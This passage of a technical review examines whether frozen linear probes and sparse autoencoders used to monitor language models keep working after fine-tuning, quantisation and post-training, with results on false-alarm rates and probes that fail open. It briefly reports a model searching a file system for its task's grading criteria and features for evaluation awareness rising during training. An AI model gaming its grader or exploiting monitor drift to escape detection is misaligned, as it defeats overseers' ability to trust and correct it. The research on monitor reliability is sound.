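The function σ sets weak features to zero. Each feature has one strength shared by all checkpoints but a separate direction at each checkpoint, given by a column of Dₖ. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows with each feature's strength times the length of its column. If a feature does not help reconstruct a checkpoint's vectors, the penalty shrinks its column for that checkpoint almost to zero.

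The length of a feature's column in Dₖ therefore indicates whether the feature is present at checkpoint k, and the column's direction shows where the feature lies. Suppose a feature for plural nouns has the columns (0.01, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) at three checkpoints. It appears between the first and the second, then turns by 90 degrees between the second and the third. If the model's vectors only rotated, from aₖ to Qaₖ, replacing Eₖ with EₖQᵀ and Dₖ with QDₖ would leave every feature strength and column length the same. Such a change of coordinates therefore changes only the columns' directions.

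Ge and colleagues checked the interpretation of column length by training linear probes to detect each feature's activity at each checkpoint. Probe error tended to be lower when the column was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

### When features appear and when they settle

In Pythia, Ge and colleagues found some features already in the randomly initialised model. These weakened around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most other features began to form around step 1,000, or 0.7% of the way through training, and typically lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. That is nearly the maximum for these features, since only 21 of the checkpoints date from step 1,000 or later.

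More complex features tended to come later. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help continue a sequence from earlier in the text, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. If the smaller Pythia-70m follows a similar schedule, an autoencoder trained on its step 3,000 checkpoint would have missed many induction features.

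Ge and colleagues also report a sharp turn, with the directions of features before step 1,000 nearly perpendicular to their directions afterwards. But these features mostly did not exist before step 1,000. Their early columns are very short, like (0.01, 0) in the example, and the direction of such a column means little. The apparent turn may largely be the features appearing for the first time.

The movement after step 1,000 is better evidence that feature directions rotate, because the features exist at both the start and the end of that period. The directions kept rotating gradually, and at the final checkpoint they still had a notable cosine similarity with their starting directions. Some of that similarity could come from the method, since Ge and colleagues initialized the decoders of all checkpoints with the same random matrix.

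Xu and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They trained a series of ordinary sparse autoencoders on checkpoints of Pythia-410M, initializing each from the previous one so that a feature would keep its number. The cosine similarity between a feature's current and final directions was low at first, rose quickly, then levelled off near 1. They also used the texts that activated each feature most strongly to judge when it had acquired its lasting meaning. Many directions kept changing after that point and settled only late in training. The model can therefore still represent a property, but no longer along a frozen probe's direction.

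The timing of the main reorganisation depends on the training recipe. *Learning to Read Out* fitted a crosscoder to unembedding weights instead of internal vectors and found the main reorganisation between steps 512 and 1,600 in three sizes of Pythia. In OLMo-2-7B the largest change came between steps 9,000 and 28,000, or 1% to 3% of the way through main pretraining, and was not clearly distinguishable from chance. Experiments with models of 31 million parameters suggest that the unembedding's learning rate affects the timing. When that rate alone was four times higher, the unembedding's typical feature peaked at step 32 instead of step 64.

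The results also depend on which checkpoints are included. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of features were classed as early features that decay, but in a dictionary fitted only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share was 0.02%. None of these studies tests one frozen linear probe across a whole run, so they don't establish a step after which its direction is safe to reuse.

Features can also change after a model's accuracy has stopped rising. Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on three checkpoints at a time and estimated how much switching off each feature would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. They divided that effect among the checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, a feature for compound nouns had its whole effect at 4 billion tokens, and a feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at 286 billion, although accuracy was about the same at both. These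 shares measure a feature's use in one task, so a feature with no effect at a checkpoint could still be present there.

Rotation cannot account for some of these changes, because it preserves angles and so cannot turn two separate directions into one. In the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, Bayazit and colleagues found that some features early in training served only one language, such as a detector for the main verb in English. Many of these language-specific features later merged into shared ones. Between 55 and 341 billion tokens, the most important features for different languages overlapped more, especially for languages in Latin script, while accuracy on grammatical agreement stayed similar. A probe that relied on a feature for a single language might need retraining after the feature merged with others, even if a Procrustes map fits the rest of the space well.

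## Measurements before and after post-training

Post-training starts from a finished model, so the new version's internal representations begin in the same coordinates as the original's. Most of those coordinates still correspond after training, but their values can change considerably, and the size of the change depends on the layer and the token.

### Inherited coordinates

Sweeney ran the same texts through a base model and a descendant, then paired each coordinate of one with a coordinate of the other to maximize the total absolute correlation. The matching ignored numbering, so a coordinate could be paired with any coordinate in the other model. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its Math version, 96.2% of coordinates were paired with the coordinate of the same number. The figure was 100% for the Base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, SmolLM2-360M and Llama-3.2-1B, and for TinyLlama after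 further pretraining on mathematics and code, or on Chinese text.

Some of the exceptions look like fitting errors. The match between Base and Math included 29 pairs with a reversed sign, and none recurred on all four text collections Sweeney tried.

The method can also identify a model's parent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B descends from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and each of its coordinates matched the coordinate with the same index in that model. The share of coordinates that matched this way was 91.5% for the Coder version of Qwen2.5, 89.6% for the Base version and 0.2% for the separately pretrained Qwen2.

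Keeping a place is a weaker property than keeping a value. In the comparison of Base with Math, the median correlation between matched coordinates was only 0.30, so one coordinate typically predicts about 9% of its partner's variation. The matching still succeeds because the other candidates correlate even less. Tools moved between the two models therefore worked only in part:

| Tool and measure | Moved unchanged | After a fitted signed permutation | After a fitted rotation | Made on the target model |
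|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, Base to Math: explained variance | 0.33 | 0.06 | −0.12 | 0.67 |
| Sentiment steering vector, Base to Math: effect | 1.18 | 1.14 | 1.34 | 1.72 |
| Sentiment steering vector, Math to Base: effect | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 1.43 |

The autoencoder's explained variance was 0.70 on its own model and fell by more than half on the other. Using a fitted map made the results worse in most cases, probably because it added estimation error to coordinates that already corresponded. A LoRA adapter for classifying film reviews raised accuracy from 0.549 to 0.844 when it was trained on the Math model and moved to the Base model, but only from 0.630 to 0.654 in the other direction.

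Shared coordinates also explain why developers can average the weights of two descendants. Sweeney fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B on different tasks, and the model with their averaged weights sorted 91.2% of news articles into the right category. Sweeney then applied a random signed permutation to one copy, which leaves that copy's answers unchanged, and averaged the weights again. The new averaged model sorted 27.0% of the articles correctly.

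### Following coordinates through a training run

Matching two versions directly may fail if they have drifted far apart, even though each coordinate kept its place. Neighbouring checkpoints are much more alike, so Sweeney tested whether matching each checkpoint to the next and combining the matches could produce a single map between the two versions.

Such a test needs a known answer that is hard to guess. Fine-tuned models keep their coordinates, so a program that ignored the data and matched each coordinate to the one with the same number would score close to 100%. Sweeney therefore gave each run its own random signed permutation before training and recorded it. Matching by number is then almost always wrong, and the recorded permutations give the correct map between any two runs. The permutations should not disturb training, because AdamW makes equivalent updates to a model and its signed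 permutations.

The score still assumes that coordinates don't exchange roles during training, which Sweeney did not prove. The recorded map scores 100% when used unchanged, but only because it serves as the correct answer.

Sweeney fine-tuned nine copies of each of two models, using three datasets and three random seeds, and saved a checkpoint every two steps. The table gives the share of coordinates recovered, averaged over 18 pairs of runs.

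| Model | Steps | Matching the final checkpoints directly | Chaining neighbouring matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 200 | 61.3% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,500 | 60.3% | 91.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 200 | 70.8% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,500 | 70.3% | 66.9% |

The 60.3% measures how often direct matching finds the right partner. That depends on how far the values have changed and how much text the matching uses, so the figure does not mean that 40% of the coordinates moved. In shorter runs of Qwen2.5-0.5B, direct matching recovered at least 99.9%. For the larger Qwen model, it did worst on pairs with different seeds, at 43.9% after 1,500 steps. On pairs that shared a seed but not a dataset, direct matching did better than the chain in six of nine cases.

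If one match in a chain wrongly sends coordinate 17 to coordinate 203, every later match starts from coordinate 203, and the error carries through to the end of the chain. In the Qwen runs, 6,728 of 6,750 links were exactly right. The worst Llama run had 728 exact links out of 750, but two bad ones, six steps apart, misplaced 1,901 and 2,017 of its 2,048 coordinates, and recovery fell to 0.3%. That many coordinates can hardly have exchanged roles within two training steps, so these were failures of the matching.

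Sweeney also used the chained maps to carry sentiment steering vectors from one run to another. After 1,500 steps, a carried vector had 80.5% of the effect of a newly computed one in Qwen and 68.4% in Llama. With maps made by matching each final checkpoint directly to the base, the figures were 18.4% and 38.9%. But the chain between two runs requires 1,502 separate fits and all the intermediate checkpoints, both of which a developer can avoid by recording the coordinates at the start.

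### Autoencoders moved from base to chat models

Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so researchers have often asked whether one trained on a base model also works on the chat model made from it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this early on three small models in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. They replaced the middle-layer vectors of Mistral-7B-Instruct with an autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The loss rose from 1.70 to 1.80 with the base model's autoencoder and to 1.78 with one trained on the chat model. Explained variance differed more, at 61% for the base model's autoencoder and 69% for the chat model's.

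These figures exclude the fewer than 1% of tokens with extremely long vectors, mostly start-of-text markers and line breaks. The base autoencoder reconstructed these tokens so badly that including them cut its explained variance to 32%. Training it on 5 million more tokens fixed this, whereas training an autoencoder from scratch took 800 million. The first Gemma 2B model was an exception. Its base autoencoder raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12, and Kissane and colleagues point to an unusually large difference between the weights of the two versions.

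*Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, later extended the comparison to text written by a 9-billion-parameter chat model. It reports that autoencoders trained on the base model again raised the loss almost as little as those trained on the chat model. It suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes the strength of old features, and that the new chat features have little influence on the next token. If so, the loss could rise only slightly even if the base autoencoders reconstruct those new features poorly.

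Chat models also receive different text from base models, which can account for much of the loss in quality. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of changing the text from that of changing the model, using six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from ordinary text to chat text, while keeping the base model and its autoencoder, increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added another 2% to 3%.

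Individual tokens can change a lot even when the average change is small. Galichin and colleagues ran identical text through both versions and found that the base and chat vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9 on 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. The base autoencoder still reconstructed these chat vectors fairly well, but with different features. Of the features active in either version on such a token, only 10% to 50% were active in both. Part of this difference may be trivial, because the encoder keeps only the 100 strongest features and a small change can swap those near the cutoff.

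Their experiment on refusal is better evidence that features change their role. For both the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, they listed the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful requests. Only five features were on both lists. When they built a direction from the chat list and removed it from the chat model, the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. With the base list, it fell only to about 70%. An old dictionary can therefore still describe the new model's vectors well even when the notes on when each feature fires are out of date.

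How well a base model's autoencoders work on the tuned version also depends on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, which generates text by gradually filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. On the instruction-tuned version, the base autoencoders worked about as well as new ones at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, but they disturbed the model's predictions clearly more than the new ones did at layer 27, the deepest tested.

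### Text positions and the answer position

Averages over all tokens also hide differences between parts of a prompt. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The models were two sizes of Gemma 3 and one model each from Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5. Each model received a German text and had to judge whether a human or an AI had written it. The texts were short chat messages, newspaper segments and summaries of textbook chapters.

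Laubrock measured performance by d′, which converts AUROC into standard deviations: d′ = √2 z(AUROC), where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 0 is chance, an AUROC of 0.76 gives a d′ of about 1, and negative values mean the order is reversed. Linear probes separated human from AI texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often near or below chance, and post-training lowered their d′ by 0.34 on average.

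To see whether the representation had changed, Laubrock standardised each version's vectors with that version's own means and spreads, then trained probes on one version and tested them on the other. The test therefore measures whether the probe's direction still works on the other version, but it doesn't detect shifts that would make a frozen probe's threshold wrong.

At the positions of the text itself, the average loss from switching versions was at most 0.15 d′ at any depth. Many of these probes already had the highest measurable score, so a small loss would not show. The short chats are a fairer test because their probes scored below that maximum, and their largest loss was 0.16 d′. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the loss grew with depth. It averaged between 0.7 and 1.9 d′ in the top third of the network on the authorship texts. Old probes still worked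 there to some extent, so post-training had changed the representation at this position without replacing all of it.

Linear CKA results were similar for OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, with values above 0.97 at the text positions and medians between 0.65 and 0.85 at the answer position. The high values are weak evidence by themselves, because using only 238 texts in about 4,000 dimensions inflates CKA. In Gemma 3, median CKA was only about 0.8 even at the text positions, yet authorship probes transferred there with little loss, so the direction for one property can evidently survive while the geometry around it changes.

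### Locating the change by exchanging parts

A probe can detect information that the model does not use, so Laubrock also combined versions by model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of another and passes the residual stream between them unchanged. This would fail between separately trained models, whose upper layers are trained on different coordinates. Every combination of a base model and its version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still predicted text fluently, which is further evidence that descendants share coordinates.

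On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43 and the SFT version −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 of 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT version scored 0.59. The reverse hybrid, with the first 8 layers from the SFT version and the other 24 from the base model, scored −0.50. The early layers thus had a large influence on the result. But both hybrids scored outside the range between the two original models, so combining the layers had effects of its own, and stitching can't show exactly where the original models compute the difference.

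Activation patching is more selective. Laubrock ran both versions on the same prompt and, at one layer, replaced one version's vectors with the other's at chosen tokens only. These are the d′ values for Apertus after an exchange at layer 16:

| Vectors exchanged | Base model with SFT vectors | SFT version with base vectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| At the text | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| At the question and answer cue after the text | −0.42 | 0.41 |

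In both Apertus and OLMo 2, exchanging the text vectors made almost no difference, and the vectors after the text accounted for the whole change. In lower layers, however, the text vectors accounted for up to 64% of the change in Apertus and none of it in OLMo 2.

The text positions are not always so stable. Laubrock repeated the analysis with negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true from false perfectly in all six base models, but some of the models answered badly, and SFT improved their answers. The d′ of OLMo 2 rose from 0.80 to 3.36 and that of Apertus from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest measurable value. In OLMo 2, inserting only the SFT version's vectors for the statement into the base model at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement. The share was still 75% when the statement came before the question, so fine-tuning had changed how this model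 represents a negated statement even before the task appears. In Apertus, most of the improvement came from the tokens after the statement.

Post-training can also change how a probe's direction relates to the property it is meant to detect. Laubrock trained a truth probe on plain statements in each model version and tested it on negated ones. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, the probes tended to score false negated statements above true ones, with d′ values of −1.28 and −1.43, as if the word "not" had no effect. After SFT, probes trained the same way had d′ values of 0.69 and 3.05.

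The training data affect how much the representation at the answer position changes. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 added judgments of authorship. On newspaper texts, switching probes between the base and fine-tuned models at the last token, in the top third of the network, reduced d′ by 0.22 without the added judgments, 2.09 with correctly labelled judgments and 0.86 with randomly labelled ones. At the text positions, the reduction was at most 0.02 in nearly all cases. Training on a question can disturb probes for that same question, even when the labels are random.

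How far a representation drifts between two versions therefore depends on the layer and the token position. The positions that change most include the last token of the prompt, where Duan's probes take their input, so a successful test in the middle of a document is weak evidence that a probe will work at the end of the prompt.

### One set of features for many training snapshots

Developers rely on inherited coordinates when they use one set of features to follow a model through post-training. Anthropic describes doing this in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, a safety report published with the model. Its researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations about two thirds of the way through the network in one post-training snapshot, and studied several early versions of the model. To find worrying behaviour during training, they regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those where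 features for concepts such as deception reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. In one flagged transcript, the model searched a file system for the grading criteria of its task.

*Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic's researchers found that features related to evaluations became active more often during Claude Sonnet 4.5's post-training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an autoencoder with 2.1 million features that was trained on the GPT-4o base model and then applied to chat conversations in post-trained versions.

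A rise in a feature's activity is easy to interpret only if the feature responds to the same content, on the same scale, in every snapshot. Suppose a feature is active when its score, w·x, exceeds 5, and scores on ordinary texts are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The feature is active on 2.3% of texts. If further training raises every score by 1, it becomes active on 15.9% of texts. The feature is now active about seven times as often, although the differences between the texts' scores have not changed.

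A vector's activity can also rise because each snapshot writes different transcripts. Developers can rule this out by running one fixed set of texts through every snapshot. Anthropic did so in one comparison, giving the base model and the final model the same openings. Emotion vectors were about equally active in both models, while vectors for rigorous and careful behaviour were more active in the final model.

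With the texts fixed, reconstruction error is a useful first check if researchers measure it separately for each snapshot and token position. A sharp rise would show that the old dictionary no longer fits. Stable error does not show that the features are unchanged, since Galichin and colleagues found good reconstructions built from different features. A stricter check uses labelled examples of the concept. The feature should separate them equally well in every snapshot, and its activity on unrelated texts should stay the same. The constant shift in the example would pass the separation test but fail the test on unrelated texts.

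Researchers can also let the dictionary change and observe which parts do. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) takes an autoencoder trained before fine-tuning and trains it further on the fine-tuned model, so that each feature keeps its number and researchers can measure how it moves. An alternative is the crosscoder, which *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) applies to base and chat models. Five million tokens were enough for Mistral-7B, which suggests that updating a dictionary for each important snapshot need not take much compute.

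Steering tests whether a feature still has the same effect on behaviour. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, which made it hard to explain new behaviour by how active a feature was. The features may still have represented the same things, since a change in how later layers respond to a direction could also change its effect. A feature can therefore still detect the same thing after an update but no longer steer the model reliably.

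## Tests of frozen probes on updated models

Post-training leaves most of a model's coordinates in place but changes their values, especially at the last token of the prompt. Whether an old probe still works depends on how the vectors change along the one direction it measures. To test this, researchers run the same prompts through the updated version and score the new vectors with the frozen probe.

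Some studies measure only AUROC, while others also check how the probe performs at the old threshold, and this choice affects how serious the problem looks.

### Ranking after quantisation and fine-tuning

Duan tested frozen probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The four tasks were to detect harmful requests, personal information and high-stakes situations (in synthetic prompts), and to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound alarming, which Duan calls refusal-compliance. For each task, Duan trained probes at six layers on five subsamples of the training data, then updated the models in twelve ways. Five updates were forms of quantisation, and the other seven used LoRA. The LoRA updates were three adapters (for general instructions, safety and privacy), merged copies of those three, and QLoRA, which here trains a safety adapter on top of a quantised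 model. Some quantised versions of Gemma were not publicly available, which left 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, task, update, layer and subsample.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Cells that lost at least 0.05 | Cells that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits while loading | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of the weights only | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
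| Quantisation of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast holds at any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, not just at 0.05. Across that range, fewer than 7% of quantisation cells fail, but more than 35% fail for each kind of fine-tuning.

The 1,680 fine-tuning cells provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only eight adapters, four for each model. A merged adapter is the same adapter added permanently to the weights, so it does not count separately. Merged and unmerged copies failed in almost exactly the same cells, so the damage comes from the change in weights and not from how a developer serves the adapter. Duan also trained the safety adapter with three random seeds, and the median change in AUROC differed by at most 0.024 between seeds.

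Updates degraded probes for some tasks much more than for others. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal-compliance. Part of this spread arises because the same loss of separation between classes lowers AUROC less when it is close to 1. Before the updates, the median AUROC was 0.993 for refusal-compliance and 0.848 for personal information. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, an update that removes 10% of the distance between the class averages lowers an AUROC of 0.993 by 0.007 and one of 0.848 by 0.025. The measured median falls were 0.005 and 0.089, which correspond to losing roughly 8% and 31% of the distance, respectively. Probes for personal information therefore lost more of their signal even after allowing for this effect.

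Duan suggests that a narrow property, such as the presence of concrete personal details, may lie along directions with little variance, which fine-tuning easily shifts. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the model to rewrite text containing personal information. But training on the behaviour a probe monitors doesn't always make the probe fail, since the refusal-compliance probes stayed comparatively stable after safety training.

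Duan trained new probes on the updated vectors in 42 cells. These probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the updates had mostly moved the signal rather than erased it. A project from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, likewise found that simple transformations of the representation space partly explain why some probes trained on base models fail on fine-tuned ones.

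### False alarms at the old threshold

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the false-positive rate that the old threshold produces after an update, which Duan did not report. They trained linear probes on publicly released models to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold so that at most 1% of a set of benign prompts reached it. Then they replaced each model with its successor without refitting the probes or thresholds.

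In the first phase, Shire and Kim covered six updates from a base model to its chat model and one from the Llama 3 base model to Llama 3.1. They repeated two of these updates on a second dataset, for nine results in total. The second phase covered nine more updates, nearly all between chat models, which they selected by a rule fixed in advance. They say that a monitor "fails closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubles and "fails open" if the rate falls by at least half.

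Monitors failed closed in eight of the nine results in the first phase. In the second phase, they failed closed in two results and failed open in one. The table shows half of the 18 results. The first four are from the Aegis 2.0 prompt dataset, and the rest are from WildGuardMix.

| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
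| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, chat models | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2, chat models | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, chat models | 1.03 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
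| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised to preference-tuned | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

In the worst case, moving from the Mistral base model to its chat model raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table lists a ratio of 17.4 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratio over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts.) AUROC fell by only 0.0058 in this case and changed by no more than that in any of the 18 cases. None of these probes is stale by Duan's criteria.

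The Mistral probe also caught twice as many harmful prompts after the update, but it raised many more false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are harmful, the probe catches about 40 of them on the old model and raises about 1,000 false alarms. On the updated model, it catches about 79 and raises about 15,000. Safe prompts with alarming words were affected most. On 250 of these, such as a question about killing a computer process, the share flagged by a Mistral probe at layer 16 rose from 5% to 48%.

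Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral's chat model, a frozen probe's false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value, and the share of harmful prompts it caught fell by half. This failure could be more dangerous than a rise in false positives, because it produces no extra alarms to investigate. Version 0.2 also changed the model's position encoding and removed a limit on how far back attention reaches. The corresponding base models differ in the same settings, but the false-positive rate hardly changed between them (a ratio of 1.01). That test used a different dataset, but it suggests that the settings alone don't explain the drops in the chat model.

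Running the same weights on another type of GPU changed the rate by less than 0.3%. The problem is not specific to linear probes, since a small neural network used as a probe failed closed in seven of the nine first-phase results.

The difference between the phases doesn't show that updates between chat models are safer. Shire and Kim had no fixed rule for choosing the updates in the first phase, and they gave the models in that phase raw text, whereas nearly all models in the second phase received text in their usual chat format.

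### How shifted scores cross a fixed threshold

An update can shift a probe's scores by a constant, which changes its operating point but not its AUROC, and it can also stretch the scores. Suppose the scores within each class are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for benign prompts and mean 2 for harmful ones. The AUROC is then 0.921, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign prompts and 37% of harmful ones.

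Now an update multiplies every score by 1.2 and adds 0.5. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.921. But benign scores now have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2, which puts the threshold only

(2.33 − 0.5) / 1.2 = 1.52

standard deviations above their mean. The probe now flags 6.4% of benign prompts and catches 68% of harmful ones. The shift alone would have given 3.4% false positives and the stretch alone 2.6%. These invented numbers come close to the Gemma-2 result, where false positives rose 6.8-fold and detection went from 41% to 68%.

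The same update raises the false-positive rate by a smaller factor when the threshold is looser. A threshold of 1.64, which flags 5% of benign prompts, would flag 17% after the update, or 3.4 times as many. In Shire and Kim's data, the false-positive rate changed by at least a factor of two in 11 of the 18 results at the 1% target, but in only six at the 5% target. Lowering every score by one standard deviation would instead cut the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.04%, much as in the Mistral release that failed open.

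Shire and Kim tested whether a change in mean and spread explains the real results. They took each benign prompt's old score s and computed

s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) σ₁ / σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values after it. This keeps the shape of the old distribution, so it doesn't assume a normal curve. They then counted how many of the adjusted scores reached the threshold. In the second phase, across 63 combinations of update and layer, the predicted change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 57. A shift without a stretch managed this in 46.

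Combinations with hardly any change are easy to predict. Among the 22 where the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model's predictions were correct in 17, while predictions from the shift alone were correct in nine. Shire and Kim fixed their main criteria before scoring the second phase, which makes the result more convincing. But the model uses μ₁ and σ₁ from the same prompts whose false-positive rate it predicts, so it can be used to explain a change after the fact but not to forecast one.

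Whether an update moves the scores depends on its direction as well as its size. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They measured how far the average benign vector moved, in standard deviations of the features, and the cosine between that movement and the probe's direction. Multiplying the distance by the cosine gives the movement along the probe's direction. The values below are for layer 12.

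| Training | Length of the shift | Cosine with the probe | Movement along the probe | Change in harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 25 steps | 28.9 | −0.001 | −0.04 | +3.9 points |
| Safety data, 100 steps | 22.3 | 0.035 | 0.8 | +10.5 points |
| Safety data, 25 steps | 51.2 | 0.041 | 2.1 | +27.4 points |

All three shifts were almost perpendicular to the probe, but a long vector can still have a large component along the probe's direction. The vectors moved less in 100 steps of safety training than in 25 steps on Alpaca, yet the probe's scores changed more. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate reached 21 times its target after 25 steps on the safety data, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on Alpaca. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful, though they do not claim to have shown this.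 On both datasets, the average error was larger after 25 steps than after longer training, so probes need to be checked again even after a brief fine-tune.

### Which stage of post-training does the damage

In OLMo-2-7B, supervised fine-tuning multiplied the false-positive rate by 5.9, while preference training and the final stage each raised it by only 5% to 6%. In Tulu 3, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1, the two stages after supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate by 22% and 10%. The large increase in OLMo-2 may be partly due to the input format, because the base model received raw text and the fine-tuned model received text in its chat format.

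Shire and Kim describe two anonymous submissions with similar results for OLMo-3. One applied frozen probes to successive post-training stages of OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between the old probes and newly fitted ones appeared after supervised fine-tuning. The other set thresholds at a 5% false-positive rate on OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. The probes' rankings held up after updates, but the false-positive rate drifted. It drifted less when the updated model had already gone through post-training than when it was a base model.

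The directions of newly fitted probes also differ more between a base model and its post-trained versions than among those versions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares directions from successive stages of Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The directions from supervised fine-tuning, preference training and the final Think model differed from one another by less than 4 degrees (cosines of at least 0.998). The base model's direction differed from them by about 44 degrees in the smaller model (cosine 0.72) and about 34 degrees in the larger one (cosine 0.83).

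A probe can still rank prompts well on an updated model whose representations have rotated. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to each base's chat model and to a reasoning model distilled by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples curated with a stronger model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the original test prompts, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on 2,474 prompts from other sources.

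The two-dimensional example in the first section explains most of this. After a 30-degree turn, a frozen probe keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of its signal. In the distilled models, Tsatsos's probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation between the classes, compared with the 82% to 86% expected from the measured angles alone. A probe's weights don't have to point along the line between the two class averages, so the probe may become misaligned by a smaller angle than that line turns. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and normally distributed scores, losing 7% of the separation lowers the AUROC by only 0.01.

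Tsatsos's test may also have been easier than it seems, because the probes partly responded to wording. They flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, and on the prompts from other sources they beat a text-only classifier by as little as 0.03 AUROC. Every version of a model has to represent the words of its prompt, so a probe that relies on them may be more likely to keep working after an update than one that detects intent. The probes' thresholds transferred less well than their rankings. Shire and Kim point out that the transferred probes flagged more benign but harmful-sounding prompts on the distilled models than on the base models.

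Reinforcement learning alone may change a model's vectors much less than distillation does. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos compared base models with checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning and found that their vectors for the same prompt had cosines of at least 0.9998. For the distilled models, the cosines were between 0.79 and 0.96. The small change from reinforcement learning would hardly affect a frozen probe, but a longer run could change the vectors more.

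Post-training can make a property easier to detect with a probe. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that new probes for truth had a lower error on every post-trained version of OLMo-3 than on the base model, whatever the number of training labels. In OLMo-2-7B, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that the accuracy of a probe for information held in the prompt rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. An old probe can therefore perform worse than a new one even if its AUROC stays the same.

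### Why the studies disagree about AUROC

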